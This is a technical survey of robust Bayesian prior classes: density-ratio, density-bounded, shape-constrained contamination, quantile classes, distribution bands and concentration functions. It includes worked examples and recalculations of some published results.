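Wang and colleagues credit Wasserman (1992), in *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors*, with proving that density-ratio classes are the only classes closed under both updating and marginalisation. Closure under updating means that a density-ratio class of priors always becomes a density-ratio class of posteriors. Closure under marginalisation means that, in a problem with several unknowns, integrating out all but one leaves a density-ratio class of distributions for the remaining unknown, with bounds obtained by integrating l and u.

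An analyst can store the whole class as two functions, no matter how much data arrive. Each new observation multiplies both functions by its likelihood. Huber's class has no such compact form after an update, because Bayes' theorem reweights each contamination differently and the posteriors no longer share a single ε.

The closure does not extend to predictions of random outcomes. Wang and colleagues, following earlier work by Rinderknecht and colleagues, note that the predictive distributions from a density-ratio class form only part of a larger density-ratio class. Using the larger class gives valid bounds, but they can be wider than necessary. For example, suppose a success probability θ has a uniform base prior and k = 2. The equation for expectations gives an exact upper probability of 0.586 for success on the next trial, while applying the factor of 2 directly to the predictive odds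 gives 0.667.

Dilation occurs when the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the outcome of an observation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, studied neighborhoods of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. They required each neighborhood to include every rearrangement, along the interval, of any density in it. Among these neighborhoods, only the factor-k classes are immune to dilation.

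A factor-k class is immune to dilation. Before the observation, the odds of an event range from o/k to ok, where o is the base odds. Afterwards they range from o′/k to o′k, where o′ is the new base odds. Dilation would require the range to widen at both ends, which is impossible because o′ would have to be smaller than o to widen the lower end and larger than o to widen the upper end. The same fixed factor also prevents the range from widening when the data contradict the prior, so an analyst who chooses this class to avoid dilation also loses any signal of conflict.

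### Lavine's density-bounded class

Lavine works with the density-bounded class, which is easy to confuse with the density-ratio class. In a density-bounded class, the prior must lie between L and U after it is scaled to total weight one. Suppose that L is half the base prior and U is twice the base prior. An event with base probability 0.1 can then have probability at most 0.2 in the density-bounded class, but up to 0.31 in the density-ratio class. The second limit is higher because a measure with weight 0.2 on the event can have as little as 0.45 elsewhere, and dividing 0.2 by the total of 0.65 gives 0.31. With identical bounds, the density-bounded class always lies inside the density-ratio class.

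The density-bounded class is also a restricted form of ε-contamination. Normalizing L gives the base prior, and ε is one minus L's total weight. In this example ε is 0.5, but U prevents the contamination from concentrating on a point. Lavine notes that when L and U are multiples of the same prior, as they are here, the class contains only priors with that prior's tail behaviour, and that an analyst often wants U to have heavier tails and L lighter ones.

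Requiring a total weight of one makes the computation harder because an analyst can no longer choose the weight at each θ separately. Raising it in one place means lowering it in another. Lavine's algorithm uses the repeated halving described in the first section and adds a way to find the maximising prior for each trial value q. With h(θ) = (φ(θ) − q) f(x|θ), that prior has density u where h is above a cut-off z and density l where h is below it. A second bisection finds the z that gives a total weight of one. The algorithm then computes the posterior expectation under this prior. If the expectation is below q, no prior in the class reaches q, and q becomes the new upper limit for the answer. If the expectation exceeds the current lower limit, it becomes the new lower limit.

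The algorithm stops when the gap between the limits is smaller than a chosen tolerance and returns their midpoint. For a density-ratio class, the cut-off is always zero, which gives the equation above for expectations and makes the inner search unnecessary.

Lavine tabulates the upper probability of success on the next trial when the density of a uniform prior may vary by a given factor in either direction.

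| Permitted density, relative to uniform | No trials | 10 failures | 10 successes and 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly uniform | 0.500 | 0.087 | 0.504 |
| 1/2 to 2 | 0.669 | 0.133 | 0.560 |
| 1/5 to 5 | 0.836 | 0.200 | 0.631 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 0.912 | 0.242 | 0.670 |

After ten failures and no successes, the reported upper probability rises from 0.087 to 0.242 as the bounds widen from an exact prior to a factor of ten each way. The exact prior should give the ordinary Bayesian answer of 1/12, or 0.083. The difference comes from the tolerance. The lower limit is always the expectation under a member of the class, so the reported midpoint can only be too high, and the entries for the exact prior exceed the correct values by up to 0.005. For the widest bounds, direct calculation gives 0.240. With the same bounds, the density-ratio class has k = 100 and an upper probability of 0.27.

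Even a factor of ten in both directions leaves a fairly informative answer after ten failures. However, a density-bounded class with bounds proportional to the base prior keeps most of the density-ratio class's insensitivity to conflict between the data and the prior. Its ranges can vary with the data, but only within the limits of the density-ratio class that contains it. With densities from half to twice the base prior, the posterior probability of a 95% interval cannot fall below 0.83, however severe the conflict.

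Lavine also considers problems with two unknowns, where bounds on the joint density can be a poor way to express an opinion. In one example, he remembers that about 1,000 people voted for his favourite candidate in a campus election, but he knows neither the total number of votes n nor the candidate's share. It is natural to bound the prior for n, and then separately bound the prior for the share given n, with the bounds centred near 1000/n. These classes differ from density-bounded classes on the pair. For example, requiring each combination of two yes-or-no variables to have probability at most one half restricts their joint distribution, but it does not limit the probability of either variable alone, or of one given the other. Lavine extends the algorithm to separate bounds of this kind.

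### Experts who disagree about a machine's lifetime

Coolen's *A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities* uses an engineering example to show how intervals of measures can express the views of different experts. The problem is when to replace a machine part that wears out, given that replacement after a failure costs ten times as much as planned replacement. The part's lifetime follows a gamma distribution with an unknown scale. The lower bound L is proportional to a gamma density for this scale, and the upper bound U is L plus c₀ times another gamma density. The constant c₀ controls the imprecision. The second density can have a different shape from the first, so the ratio of the bounds can vary with the scale.

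Coolen interprets an expert's lower probability as the highest price at which the expert would buy a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which the expert would sell it. Three hypothetical experts state these prices for failure within 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. For failure within 24 months, expert B gives 0.60 to 0.78 and expert C gives 0.80 to 0.96. B would sell the bet to C at 0.79, so their disagreement goes beyond vagueness. Fitting the model to each expert's prices gives a c₀ of 0.59 for B and 1.57 for C.

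The analysis gives a range of expected cost per month for each replacement age, in units where a planned replacement costs 1. For replacement at 12 months, the range is 0.11 to 0.12 for expert A and 0.12 to 0.23 for expert C. Coolen sees good arguments for replacement at 12 or 15 months, but choosing an age from these ranges requires a further rule.

When failures come in, Coolen updates the two gamma densities by Bayes' theorem. He considers the theorem unsuitable for updating imprecision, so he also divides c₀ by 1 + n/ξ, where n is the number of observed failures and ξ is the number of failures that would be worth as much as the expert's initial information. With ξ = 5, ten observed failures cut c₀ to a third. In one hypothetical case, the cost range at 12 months shrinks from 0.10–0.22 to 0.11–0.13. Part of this narrowing comes from the extra rule and depends on the decision maker's choice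 of ξ. Coolen calls the approach "semi-Bayesian", and it cannot be used to find what the priors in the class imply by Bayes' theorem.

### Models that an analyst can only simulate

All of these formulas need the likelihood. For many scientific models, nobody can compute it, but simulating data for any value of θ is easy. Simulation-based inference handles such models by generating many pairs of parameters and artificial data sets and learning the relation between them. In an "amortized" method, a neural network is trained to approximate the posterior for any data set, so each new posterior takes very little computation after training.

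Wang and colleagues apply density-ratio classes to these models. They scale l and u so that each integrates to one, then treat them as two ordinary priors. For each prior they simulate parameters and data, reduce the data to a few summary statistics S, and train networks on the results. This gives the shapes of the two posterior bounds but not their relative heights, which depend on r(S). By Bayes' theorem, the marginal likelihood at any value of θ equals the prior density times the likelihood, divided by the posterior density. The unknown likelihood cancels in the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, leaving only prior and posterior densities. The networks supply the posterior densities, and averaging over many values of θ reduces the error. The analysis takes about as much work as two ordinary ones.

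Wang and colleagues also use r(S) to check for conflict between the data and the whole class. A large r(S) means the data fit the broader prior much better than the narrower one. The check computes the upper probability, over the class, of an r(S) at least as large as the observed one, and a value near zero indicates conflict. For a factor-k class, r(S) is constant, so this check is impossible and they suggest a different statistic.

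The check loses power as the class grows. One of their examples has 100 measurements without bias and 1,000 with a bias that is small under the priors (standard deviation about 0.1). Suppose the first mean is 0 and the second is 0.4. Their formula gives 0.006, a clear conflict, when the total weight of U is 1.11 times that of L, but 0.36 for the same data when it is 100 times that of L.

A second example uses a Poisson model, in which the mean and variance are equal, and the counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, which have a sample mean of 1 and a sample variance of 5. U has three times the weight of L. The check gives 0.998 when S is the mean, 0.956 when S contains both statistics and 0.164 when S is the variance alone. Wang and colleagues read the last value as some conflict with the prior, although 0.164 is only weak evidence of one, and their diagnostics suggest that one of the networks was unreliable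 in that case. The other two values should be equal, because in a Poisson model the sample variance adds no information about θ once the sample mean is known. Their difference is a rough guide to the approximation error.

They then chose new bounds that agreed with the variance and tested whether the mean contradicted it. The check on the whole class gave 0.793, indicating no problem. Ordinary checks on the two bounding priors gave 0.003 and 0.039, correctly indicating a problem with the Poisson model. Wang and colleagues prefer the ordinary checks for testing the sampling model, since doubt about the prior doesn't affect whether that model is right.

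The largest application concerns the movements of 66 toads over 63 days. The model has three parameters, two for the length of overnight moves and one for the chance of returning to an earlier refuge, and Wang and colleagues summarised the data with 24 statistics. They took U to be uniform over a box of parameter values and L to be a third of a uniform density over a box narrower in one parameter, and repeated the analysis for each parameter in turn. In all three cases, ordinary checks for conflict between one-day and two-day movements, made with the bounding priors, gave values below 0.001. Apparently no single set of parameter values can explain both, and no prior in the class would change that.

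In another test, on a simulated animal population, they trained on 100,000 simulations for each bound. Loosening the prior bounds for one parameter mainly widened the posterior bounds for that parameter. Both applications have only three parameters. Combining separate bounds for many parameters makes the joint class very large, and Wang and colleagues consider choosing bounds in high dimensions an unsolved problem.

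## Shape constraints on the contamination

An expert who draws a bell-shaped prior is giving an opinion about location and also about shape, since the curve makes values of θ less plausible further from the centre. Huber's class includes priors that contradict this opinion about shape, which is why narrow spikes can set the ends of its posterior ranges. Berger and Berliner kept the base prior π0 and the error ε but also studied two restricted sets of contaminations. The first contains every symmetric, unimodal q. A unimodal density rises to a single peak, at a value called the mode, and falls away on both sides. The second contains every q that leaves the whole prior, (1 − ε)π0 + εq, unimodal.

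Under either restriction, the contamination's peak must stay at the mode of π0. A spike at θ = 3.60 has only one peak, so if the contamination could peak anywhere, the class would again include all the priors the restriction is meant to exclude.

### Cutting a density into uniform slices

The class of symmetric unimodal densities is still infinite, but every such density with its mode at 0 is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals from −z to z, and only the weights differ. For example, take a triangular density that rises from 0 at θ = −1 to 1 at θ = 0 and falls back to 0 at θ = 1. Cut the triangle into thin horizontal slices of equal thickness. Each slice has constant height over an interval from −z to z, so it is a uniform distribution weighted by the slice's area, which is proportional to z. Stacking the slices rebuilds the triangle.

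Choosing q now means choosing weights for z. As in the first section, the ends of a posterior range occur at extreme members of the class, which here are the priors whose contamination is a single uniform distribution. The analyst therefore needs to search over only one number, z. If the best z is zero, the uniform is a point mass at the mode.

Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, derived ranges for the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the probability of a set under unimodal contaminations, both with and without a symmetry requirement. Without symmetry, a slice can extend further on one side of the mode than the other. It is then a mixture of a uniform distribution to the left of the mode and one to the right, so the best q is again a single uniform, with one end at the mode.

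The normal example from Huber's class, again with ε = 0.1, shows how the calculation works. At x = 3, the 95% credible interval C runs from 0.40 to 3.60. The symmetric contamination that makes C least probable is uniform between about −5.2 and 5.2. The average likelihood under this uniform is 0.0693 from values inside C and 0.0255 from values outside. With the base prior's contributions of 0.0439 and 0.0463 as before, the lower bound is

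(0.0439 + 0.0069) / (0.0463 + 0.0069 + 0.0025) = 0.91.

The bound under arbitrary contamination was 0.55. A uniform distribution wide enough to reach the well-supported values above 3.60 also covers all of C, which puts much of its weight on the interval whose probability it is meant to lower.

Finding the range of the posterior variance takes another step because the variance is not ratio-linear. The variance is the smallest posterior expected squared distance between θ and any fixed number c. For each c, this expected squared distance is ratio-linear, so the usual method gives its range over the class. The lower variance is the smallest lower end of these ranges as c varies and, under mild conditions, the upper variance is the smallest upper end.

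### Priors that are flat on one or two intervals

Requiring the whole prior to be unimodal restricts the contamination q less than requiring q itself to be unimodal, because q may have a peak away from the prior's mode as long as the total prior density never increases with distance from that mode. Sivaganesan found the range of an interval's posterior probability for this class, assuming that the likelihood is also unimodal.

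The contamination is extra weight, 10% of the total, that the analyst adds to the curve 0.9π0. To make C more probable, the analyst would like to put it all where the likelihood is highest. But raising the density at θ = 1 above its height at θ = 0.5 would create a second peak, so the density at 0.5 has to rise as well. The most efficient arrangement is a shelf. The prior follows 0.9π0 out to some point s, stays at that height until the extra weight runs out at a point t, and then drops back to 0.9π0. Once s is fixed, the total weight determines t, so the search is again over one number. If the shelf starts at the mode, it can also be higher than 0.9π0 is there, and the search is then over its height.

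To make C less probable, the extra weight should go outside C, possibly on both sides. The extreme prior can then have two shelves, whose four end points must satisfy one constraint on total weight, leaving three numbers to choose. Often one shelf is enough. At x = 3, values below 0.40 fit the data so poorly that all of the extra weight should go on the right. The best shelf runs from 2.48 to about 5.0. It puts roughly 30% of the extra weight inside C because a shelf starting at 3.60 would be so low that it would have to extend far beyond the values that the data support.

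Shelf priors are easier to defend than Huber's extreme priors because they preserve two of the expert's judgments: where the most plausible value lies, and that plausibility never increases with distance from it. A flat stretch with a sudden drop is still an odd opinion, and its position still depends on the data.

### The normal example, recalculated

The ranges that Sivaganesan reports for the 95% interval, 0.945 to 0.951 at x = 1 and 0.861 to 0.963 at x = 3, are too narrow for the class as he defines it. The prior that he gives for the upper end at x = 1 is flat between 0 and 1.81, at a height of 0.254. Its shelf adds 0.0356 to both the numerator and the denominator of the posterior probability:

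(0.1667 + 0.0356) / (0.1755 + 0.0356) = 0.958.

So a prior in the class gives a posterior probability above the reported maximum of 0.951. The paper's formula for this probability omits a factor of 1/ε from its integrals, and with the same prior that formula gives 0.951. The omission doesn't explain the figures at x = 3, where the formula gives an upper end of 0.954, but the paper reports 0.963.

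The table gives recalculated ranges for all of the contamination classes.

| Contaminations allowed, ε = 0.1 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.552 to 0.973 | 0.07 to 1.00 |
| Any that keep the whole prior unimodal | 0.914 to 0.959 | 0.789 to 0.972 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| Unimodal | 0.942 to 0.958 | 0.887 to 0.964 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | 0.944 to 0.956 | 0.913 to 0.958 | 0.63 to 0.98 |

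Keeping the whole prior unimodal cuts the width of the range by a little more than half at both x = 1 and x = 3. The published figures imply a much larger reduction, making the range at x = 1 about sixteen times narrower than Huber's. Nearly all of the narrowing is at the lower end. The upper end hardly moves because the best-supported values of θ lie inside C, where a shelf can put mass on them almost as well as a spike can.

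The correction could change the decision of the analyst who would act in the same way whenever the probability of C exceeded 0.8. At x = 3, the published lower bound of 0.861 is above this threshold, but the recalculated bound of 0.789 is just below it. The analyst could still act if the expert agreed that the contamination itself should be unimodal, which raises the bound to 0.887. That assumption is stronger and harder to ask an expert about, because it concerns the error in the stated prior rather than the expert's opinion as a whole.

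Under shape constraints, the range still widens noticeably when the prior and data conflict, unlike under a factor-k class. With symmetric unimodal contamination, it widens from 0.012 at x = 1 to 0.35 at x = 5. This range grows more slowly than Huber's because a unimodal contamination that reaches a distant observation has to spread its weight over the whole distance from the mode. The contamination's marginal likelihood therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/x, while m0 falls much faster, so the contamination still dominates if the conflict is severe enough.

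### Test scores and component lifetimes

Sivaganesan's second example, taken from a 1985 textbook by Berger, concerns a child's intelligence test. The score is normally distributed around the child's true ability with a standard deviation of 10, and the base prior for ability is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. With ε = 0.1 and the extra requirement that every prior has its median at 100, the posterior probability that the child's ability exceeds 100 ranges from 0.89 to 0.91 at a score of 115 and from 0.98 to 0.99 at a score of 125. Arbitrary contamination with no condition on the median would give 0.82 to 0.92 at a score of 115.

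Some of this improvement comes from fixing the median rather than from the shape constraint. With the median fixed at 100, half of the contamination's weight must lie on each side of it, so at most 5% of the prior weight, instead of 10%, can work against the conclusion.

The third example uses a skewed base prior for the mean lifetime of electronic components, with its peak at 1,000 hours. The lifetimes are exponentially distributed, and five tested components last 6,500 hours in total. Sivaganesan finds that the posterior probability of a mean lifetime above 800 hours ranges from 0.91 to 0.96. The prior that gives the lower end has a single shelf, from 620 to 930 hours. Recalculation gives 0.916 to 0.955, so there is no large error here like the one in the normal example. The base prior gives 0.949, and arbitrary contamination would lower the bottom of the range only to 0.885.

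### The cap on the height at the mode

Unimodality rules out spikes everywhere except at the mode, where a spike still leaves the prior with a single peak. Sivaganesan therefore adds a cap, h0, on the prior density at the mode. The lowest possible cap is the height of (1 − ε)π0 at the mode, and a very high cap has no effect. He suggests choosing h0 from an expert's upper limit on the probability of some interval around the mode.

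The cap usually has little effect on the probability of an interval C. If the mode lies well inside C, a spike at the mode and a low shelf beside it both put weight inside C and differ only in how well they fit the data. In the normal example at x = 1, the upper end is 0.958 with the lowest cap and 0.959 without one. At x = 3, the lower end does not change because its shelf starts far from the mode. Sivaganesan notes that the cap matters more for posterior expectations of functions that vary sharply near the mode.

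He also reports that the cap had little or no effect in his examples, but it does have an effect in the intelligence test, where the boundary of the set is the mode. A spike just below 100 lies entirely outside the set "ability above 100", at the value outside it that best explains a score of 115. The lower end of the range is 0.89 with the lowest cap and 0.855 without one. Analysts often want to know whether a quantity lies above or below the value that the prior favours, and in such cases they have to ask the expert about the height of the peak.

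### More than one unknown

Shape constraints become harder to use when θ has several components, and "unimodal" can then be defined in more than one way. One natural definition requires that the density never increase along any straight line away from the mode. A contamination that is uniform over a narrow cone with its tip at the mode satisfies this definition. In ten dimensions, however, half of such a cone's volume lies in the outermost 7% of its length, so the contamination can put much of its weight close to a distant point, almost as Huber's spikes do. Stricter definitions exclude such cones but make the extreme priors harder to find. For problems with several parameters, Bose used classes built from mixtures.

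### Choosing one prior from the class

Berger and Berliner gave more space to a second use of the ε-contamination class, selecting a single prior from it using the data. They select the prior with the largest marginal likelihood, which is the one that makes the observed data most probable. I. J. Good had named this procedure Type-II maximum likelihood in 1965. It applies maximum likelihood to the choice of a distribution for θ instead of a value of θ.

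The marginal likelihood under a contaminated prior is (1 − ε)m0 + εm_q, where m0 and m_q are the marginal likelihoods under the base prior and the contamination q. Because the base prior and ε are fixed, maximising this sum only requires maximising m_q. If q is unrestricted, the maximising choice is a point mass at the peak of the likelihood. In the normal example at x = 3, the resulting posterior implausibly gives the exact value θ = 3 a probability of 46%. Shape constraints prevent this. If q must be symmetric and unimodal, the earlier slicing argument shows that the best q is the uniform distribution with the highest average likelihood. If only the whole prior must be unimodal, the selected prior has a single flat section.

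The table shows the result for symmetric unimodal contaminations with ε = 0.1.

| x | Best contamination | Its posterior weight | Posterior mean, base prior | Posterior mean, selected prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Point mass at 0 | 12% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Uniform from −4.1 to 4.1 | 19% | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| 5 | Uniform from −6.4 to 6.4 | 69% | 3.33 | 4.38 |

At x = 5 the selected prior largely overrides the expert's opinion, and the estimate moves most of the way from the base prior's estimate to the observation. The analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand how much conflict would justify this. At x = 1 the estimate instead moves closer to 0 than the base prior alone would put it, because the observation is close enough to 0 that a point mass there fits it better than the base prior does.

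Empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the prior from the data, rely on the same idea. They suit problems with many similar unknowns, such as the accident rates of 500 road junctions, where the spread of the observed rates is evidence about the distribution of the true ones. Type-II maximum likelihood is an ordinary Bayesian analysis when ε = 0, a purely empirical Bayes method when ε = 1, because the base prior then has no influence, and a compromise between the two for values in between.

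*Robust Linear Static Panel Data Models Using ε-Contamination* (Baltagi, Bresson and colleagues, 2014) applies this compromise to panel data, which are repeated observations of the same people, firms or places. Its base prior for the regression coefficients is normal, with a centre and spread fixed in advance. The contamination is also normal and at least as spread out, with a centre and spread estimated from the data. The estimated coefficients are a weighted average of the ordinary Bayes estimate and an empirical Bayes estimate. The weight on the ordinary estimate is (1 − ε)m0 / [(1 − ε)m0 + εm_q], with m_q at its maximum.

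With many observations, even a modest misfit of the base prior makes m_q far larger than m0, and the weight on the ordinary estimate falls towards zero. In the model of Baltagi and colleagues, this weight cannot exceed 1 − ε, because the base prior is itself a permitted contamination and the best contamination therefore fits at least as well, although they write that the weight approaches one when the base prior agrees with the data. In their simulations, a version with an extra layer of priors performed relatively well against standard estimators, and they illustrate the method with data on earnings and crime. These results concern the accuracy of the estimates, not how much they depend on the prior.

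An obvious objection to Type-II maximum likelihood is that it uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. For example, with ε = 1, no restriction on q, and a single observation x, the procedure selects a point mass at x. The posterior is then certain that θ equals x, even though the observation has a standard deviation of 1. Shape constraints make the overconfidence less extreme, but nobody held the uniform prior from −4.1 to 4.1 before seeing x = 3. The objection applies fully with one unknown and one observation, but it is weaker in the example of the 500 junctions, where each junction only slightly influences the prior used to estimate its own rate.

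The procedure also returns a single prior, so it gives no posterior range. At x = 5, the selected prior gives the 95% interval a posterior probability of 0.65, while across the whole class that probability ranges from 0.63 to 0.98. Berger and Berliner, as quoted by Baltagi and colleagues, describe the aim as finding "a hopefully robust prior". To check whether the selected prior is robust in a particular case, the analyst has to compute the posterior range separately.

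## Quantile classes and distribution bands

Contamination and density-ratio classes start from a complete prior distribution, but experts rarely have one in mind. An expert can more easily say that a quantity has one chance in four of lying below some value. Statisticians usually fit a smooth distribution to a few such statements, which adds details the expert never gave. A quantile class instead contains every prior that agrees with the statements.

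### Fixing the probabilities of a few intervals

An analyst defines a quantile class by dividing the possible values of θ into cells and fixing the probability of each cell. The class contains every prior that agrees with those probabilities. Sivaganesan credits Mark Berliner and Prem Goel with the first study of it, in 1986. The success-rate example from the first section is a quantile class with two cells. One cell contains θ = 0.1 and has probability 0.8, and the other contains 0.8 and 0.9 and has total probability 0.2.

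The test from the first section requires the prior that maximises the average of h(θ) = (φ(θ) − q) f(x|θ). This prior is easy to find because each cell's probability is fixed, so the analyst can treat the cells separately and put each cell's whole probability on the point where h is highest. An extreme prior therefore has one point mass per cell.

Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, use a normal base prior with mean 0 and variance 2 and consider the posterior probability that θ ≤ 0. This prior has quartiles at −0.954 and 0.954. Suppose the expert confirms only these quartiles, so the three cells have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the observation is x = 1. The posterior probability that θ ≤ 0 is 0.21 under the base prior, but ranges from 0 to 1 over the quantile class. It is close to 1 when the prior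 puts the middle half of its weight on θ = 0 and the upper quarter on a value so large that the observation effectively rules it out, because almost no posterior probability then remains above zero.

If the expert adds a third statement, that θ is equally likely to be above or below 0, the range narrows considerably, to between 0.07 and 0.55. It is still wide because the class includes priors that put their outer quarters of probability on values the data exclude and their inner quarters wherever they have the most effect.

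Anthony O'Hagan and James Berger added unimodality to rule out such priors. With a single peak at 0 and the same three quartiles, the range narrows to 0.17 to 0.50. At the lower end, the prior can no longer concentrate its probability near θ = 1, because a density that decreases away from 0 must also cover the values in between. At the upper end, the prior can still put half its probability in a spike at 0 and spread the outer quarters so thinly that they have little effect. Exact calculations with unimodal quantile classes can be difficult, so O'Hagan and Berger also studied quasiunimodality, a looser condition that is easier to handle.

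### Quantiles combined with contamination

Elías Moreno and Juan Antonio Cano instead kept the expert's curve as a base prior π0 and considered the priors (1 − ε)π0 + εq in which the contamination q gives each cell its stated probability, as π0 does. These are exactly the priors that belong to both the quantile class and Huber's class. The extreme contamination has one point mass per cell, and the remaining 1 − ε of the probability is distributed according to π0.

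The table gives the range for the probability that θ ≤ 0 at x = 1.

| Class | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles at ±0.954 | 0 | 1 |
| Quartiles and median | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Quartiles and median, single peak at 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Arbitrary contamination, ε = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Contamination matching the quartiles, ε = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Contamination matching quartiles and median, ε = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

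Moreno and colleagues report a width of 0.14 for contamination that matches the quartiles, but the correct width is 0.17, from 0.15 to 0.32. The contamination that gives 0.15 puts a quarter of its weight far to the left, half at 0.954 and a quarter at 1. The one that gives 0.32 puts a quarter at −0.954, half at 0 and a quarter far to the right. Both satisfy the quartile conditions. The width they report for the class that also fixes the median, 0.081, is correct.

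To choose the next question for the expert, the analyst can allow contamination in one cell at a time and compute the range. At x = 1, the middle cell alone gives a range of width 0.14, and the two outer cells give 0.01 and 0.02. The full range therefore cannot become narrower than 0.14, however finely the expert divides the outer cells. A single question about the median, which splits the middle cell, reduces the width to 0.08.

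Moreno and colleagues argue that an expert is typically less sure of the tails of a prior than of its centre, so they let ε vary with θ. They prove that the stated cell probabilities are preserved only if ε is constant within each cell. Otherwise a contamination could concentrate where ε is large and raise the cell's total probability. They suggest values of ε from 0.1 in the centre to 0.4 in the tails. With no contamination in the middle cell and 0.5 in the outer ones, the range at x = 1 is 0.09 wide, which they consider a more realistic measure of robustness. But the boundary of the hypothesis lies inside the middle cell, and most of the reduction comes from assuming that the expert's curve is exactly right there, which an expert who confirmed only two quartiles has not claimed.

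Fixing quantiles also limits the effect of prior-data conflict. For the 95% credible interval at x = 3, Huber's class with ε = 0.1 gave a lower probability of 0.55. If the contamination must match the two quartiles, only a quarter of it can lie above 0.954, and the lower probability rises to 0.79. This is about the same as the bound for contaminations that keep the whole prior unimodal.

### Bands around the cumulative distribution

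A cumulative distribution function F gives, for each θ, the probability of a value no larger than θ. A quantile class fixes F at a few points and leaves it free to rise in any way between them. A distribution band instead limits F everywhere. It contains every prior with

F_L(θ) ≤ F(θ) ≤ F_U(θ) for all θ,

where F_L and F_U are two given distribution functions. Basu and DasGupta (1995), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Distribution Bands*, developed this class, which Basu, in *Robustness of Bayesian and classical inference under distribution bands and shape-restricted families*, had treated in a doctoral thesis at Purdue University.

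Two standard ways of measuring the distance between distributions produce bands. A Kolmogorov neighborhood of a base prior with distribution function F0 contains every F that differs from F0 by at most δ at any θ, so its bounds are F0 − δ and F0 + δ, cut off at 0 and 1. A Lévy neighborhood also allows a sideways shift:

F0(θ − δ) − δ ≤ F(θ) ≤ F0(θ + δ) + δ.

The Lévy distance's allowance for sideways shifts matters when the base prior has point masses. Moving a point mass of 0.3 from θ = 2 to θ = 2.01 changes F by 0.3 between those points, so the Kolmogorov distance is 0.3, but the Lévy distance is only 0.01.

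Basu found that the search for a posterior range usually involves only a few numbers, even though a band contains infinitely many curves. F should be as low as the band allows where h rises with θ, to move weight to the right, and as high as the band allows where h falls, to move weight to the left. At a peak of h, F jumps from the lower bound to the upper one. At a trough it should drop back, but a distribution function cannot decrease, so it stays level until the lower bound reaches that height. Only the height of each level stretch has to be chosen, and h usually has one or two troughs.

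Basu worked through examples including normal and binomial ones, and concluded that posterior answers are robust when the band is tight, even though the class is rich. In the normal example with x = 1, the range for the probability that θ ≤ 0 narrows from 0.10 to 0.36 under a Kolmogorov neighborhood with δ = 0.05, to 0.18 to 0.24 with δ = 0.01.

A tight band does not protect against conflict between the prior and the observation, however. At x = 5 the 95% credible interval runs from 1.73 to 4.93, and with δ = 0.01 its posterior probability can fall to 0.19. A prior in the band can move a weight of only about 0.01 to θ = 5, but the marginal likelihood under the base prior is 0.0036, so this small weight contributes more to the marginal likelihood than the rest of the prior does. Arias-Nicolás, Ruggeri and Suárez-Llorens (2016), in *New Classes of Priors Based on Stochastic Orders and Distortion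 Functions*, note that the Kolmogorov distance is insensitive to differences in the tails. Two priors that are very close by this measure can therefore give very different posteriors after a surprising observation.

Basu also considered bands whose members must be symmetric and unimodal about a fixed point. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues instead transform F0 into a lower and an upper prior, for example 1 − (1 − F0)^α and F0^α with α > 1. When α is a whole number, these are the distributions of the smallest and largest of α independent draws from the base prior. Their "distorted band" contains every prior π for which two ratios increase with θ: the density of π over that of the lower prior, and the density of the upper prior over that of π. Every such prior also lies in the ordinary band between the two distribution functions.

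Bayes' theorem multiplies all of these densities by the same likelihood, which cancels from the ratios, so the posteriors keep the same order. Two ordinary analyses, one with each bounding prior, therefore give the exact range of the posterior mean, or of the posterior expectation of any other monotone function of θ. With α = 1.2, the bounding priors are at most 0.067 from F0 in Kolmogorov distance. At x = 1, the posterior probability that θ ≤ 0 ranges from 0.19 to 0.24 over the distorted band, and from 0.07 to 0.42 over the whole Kolmogorov neighborhood of that radius. However, with these power functions, no prior in the distorted band can have heavier tails than the base prior, so the band is unsuitable for an analyst who doubts the base prior's tails.

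### Neighborhoods that treat all events alike

A distribution function gives the probabilities of sets of the form "θ is at most t". A total variation neighborhood contains every prior that gives each event a probability within ε of its base probability. Moving weight ε from the values where h is lowest to the point where h is highest produces a prior that reaches the end of a posterior range.

The concentration function, which Donato Cifarelli and Eugenio Regazzini introduced in 1987, describes the whole pattern of differences between a prior π and the base prior π0. It extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of income goes to the poorest part of a population. To find the function's value c(x), we sort the values of θ by the density ratio π(θ)/π0(θ), from lowest to highest, and take values from the start until they hold a share x of π0's weight. The share of π's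 weight on those same values is c(x). If the two priors are identical, c(x) = x.

As Ruggeri (2010), in *Nonparametric Bayesian robustness*, explains, c(x) is essentially the smallest probability that π gives to any event with base probability x. Every such event therefore satisfies

c(x) ≤ π(A) ≤ 1 − c(1 − x).

For example, if the base prior is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and a second prior has density 2θ, then c(x) = x², and any event with a base probability of 0.5 has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 under the second prior. The density 2(1 − θ) puts more weight on small values of θ instead of large ones, but it has the same concentration function because the function measures how strongly two priors differ, not where they differ.

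In *On Defining Neighbourhoods of Measures through the Concentration Function*, Fortini and Ruggeri (1994) used this comparison to define a class of priors. The analyst chooses a convex, non-decreasing curve g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) ≤ 1, and the class contains every prior whose concentration function is at least g everywhere. Setting g(x) = (1 − ε)x gives Huber's class, and setting g(x) = max(0, x − ε) gives the total variation neighborhood. Other curves give density-bounded and density-ratio neighborhoods. In a companion paper, Fortini and Ruggeri (1994) showed that searching the class's extreme members is enough to find the range of prior and posterior expectations.

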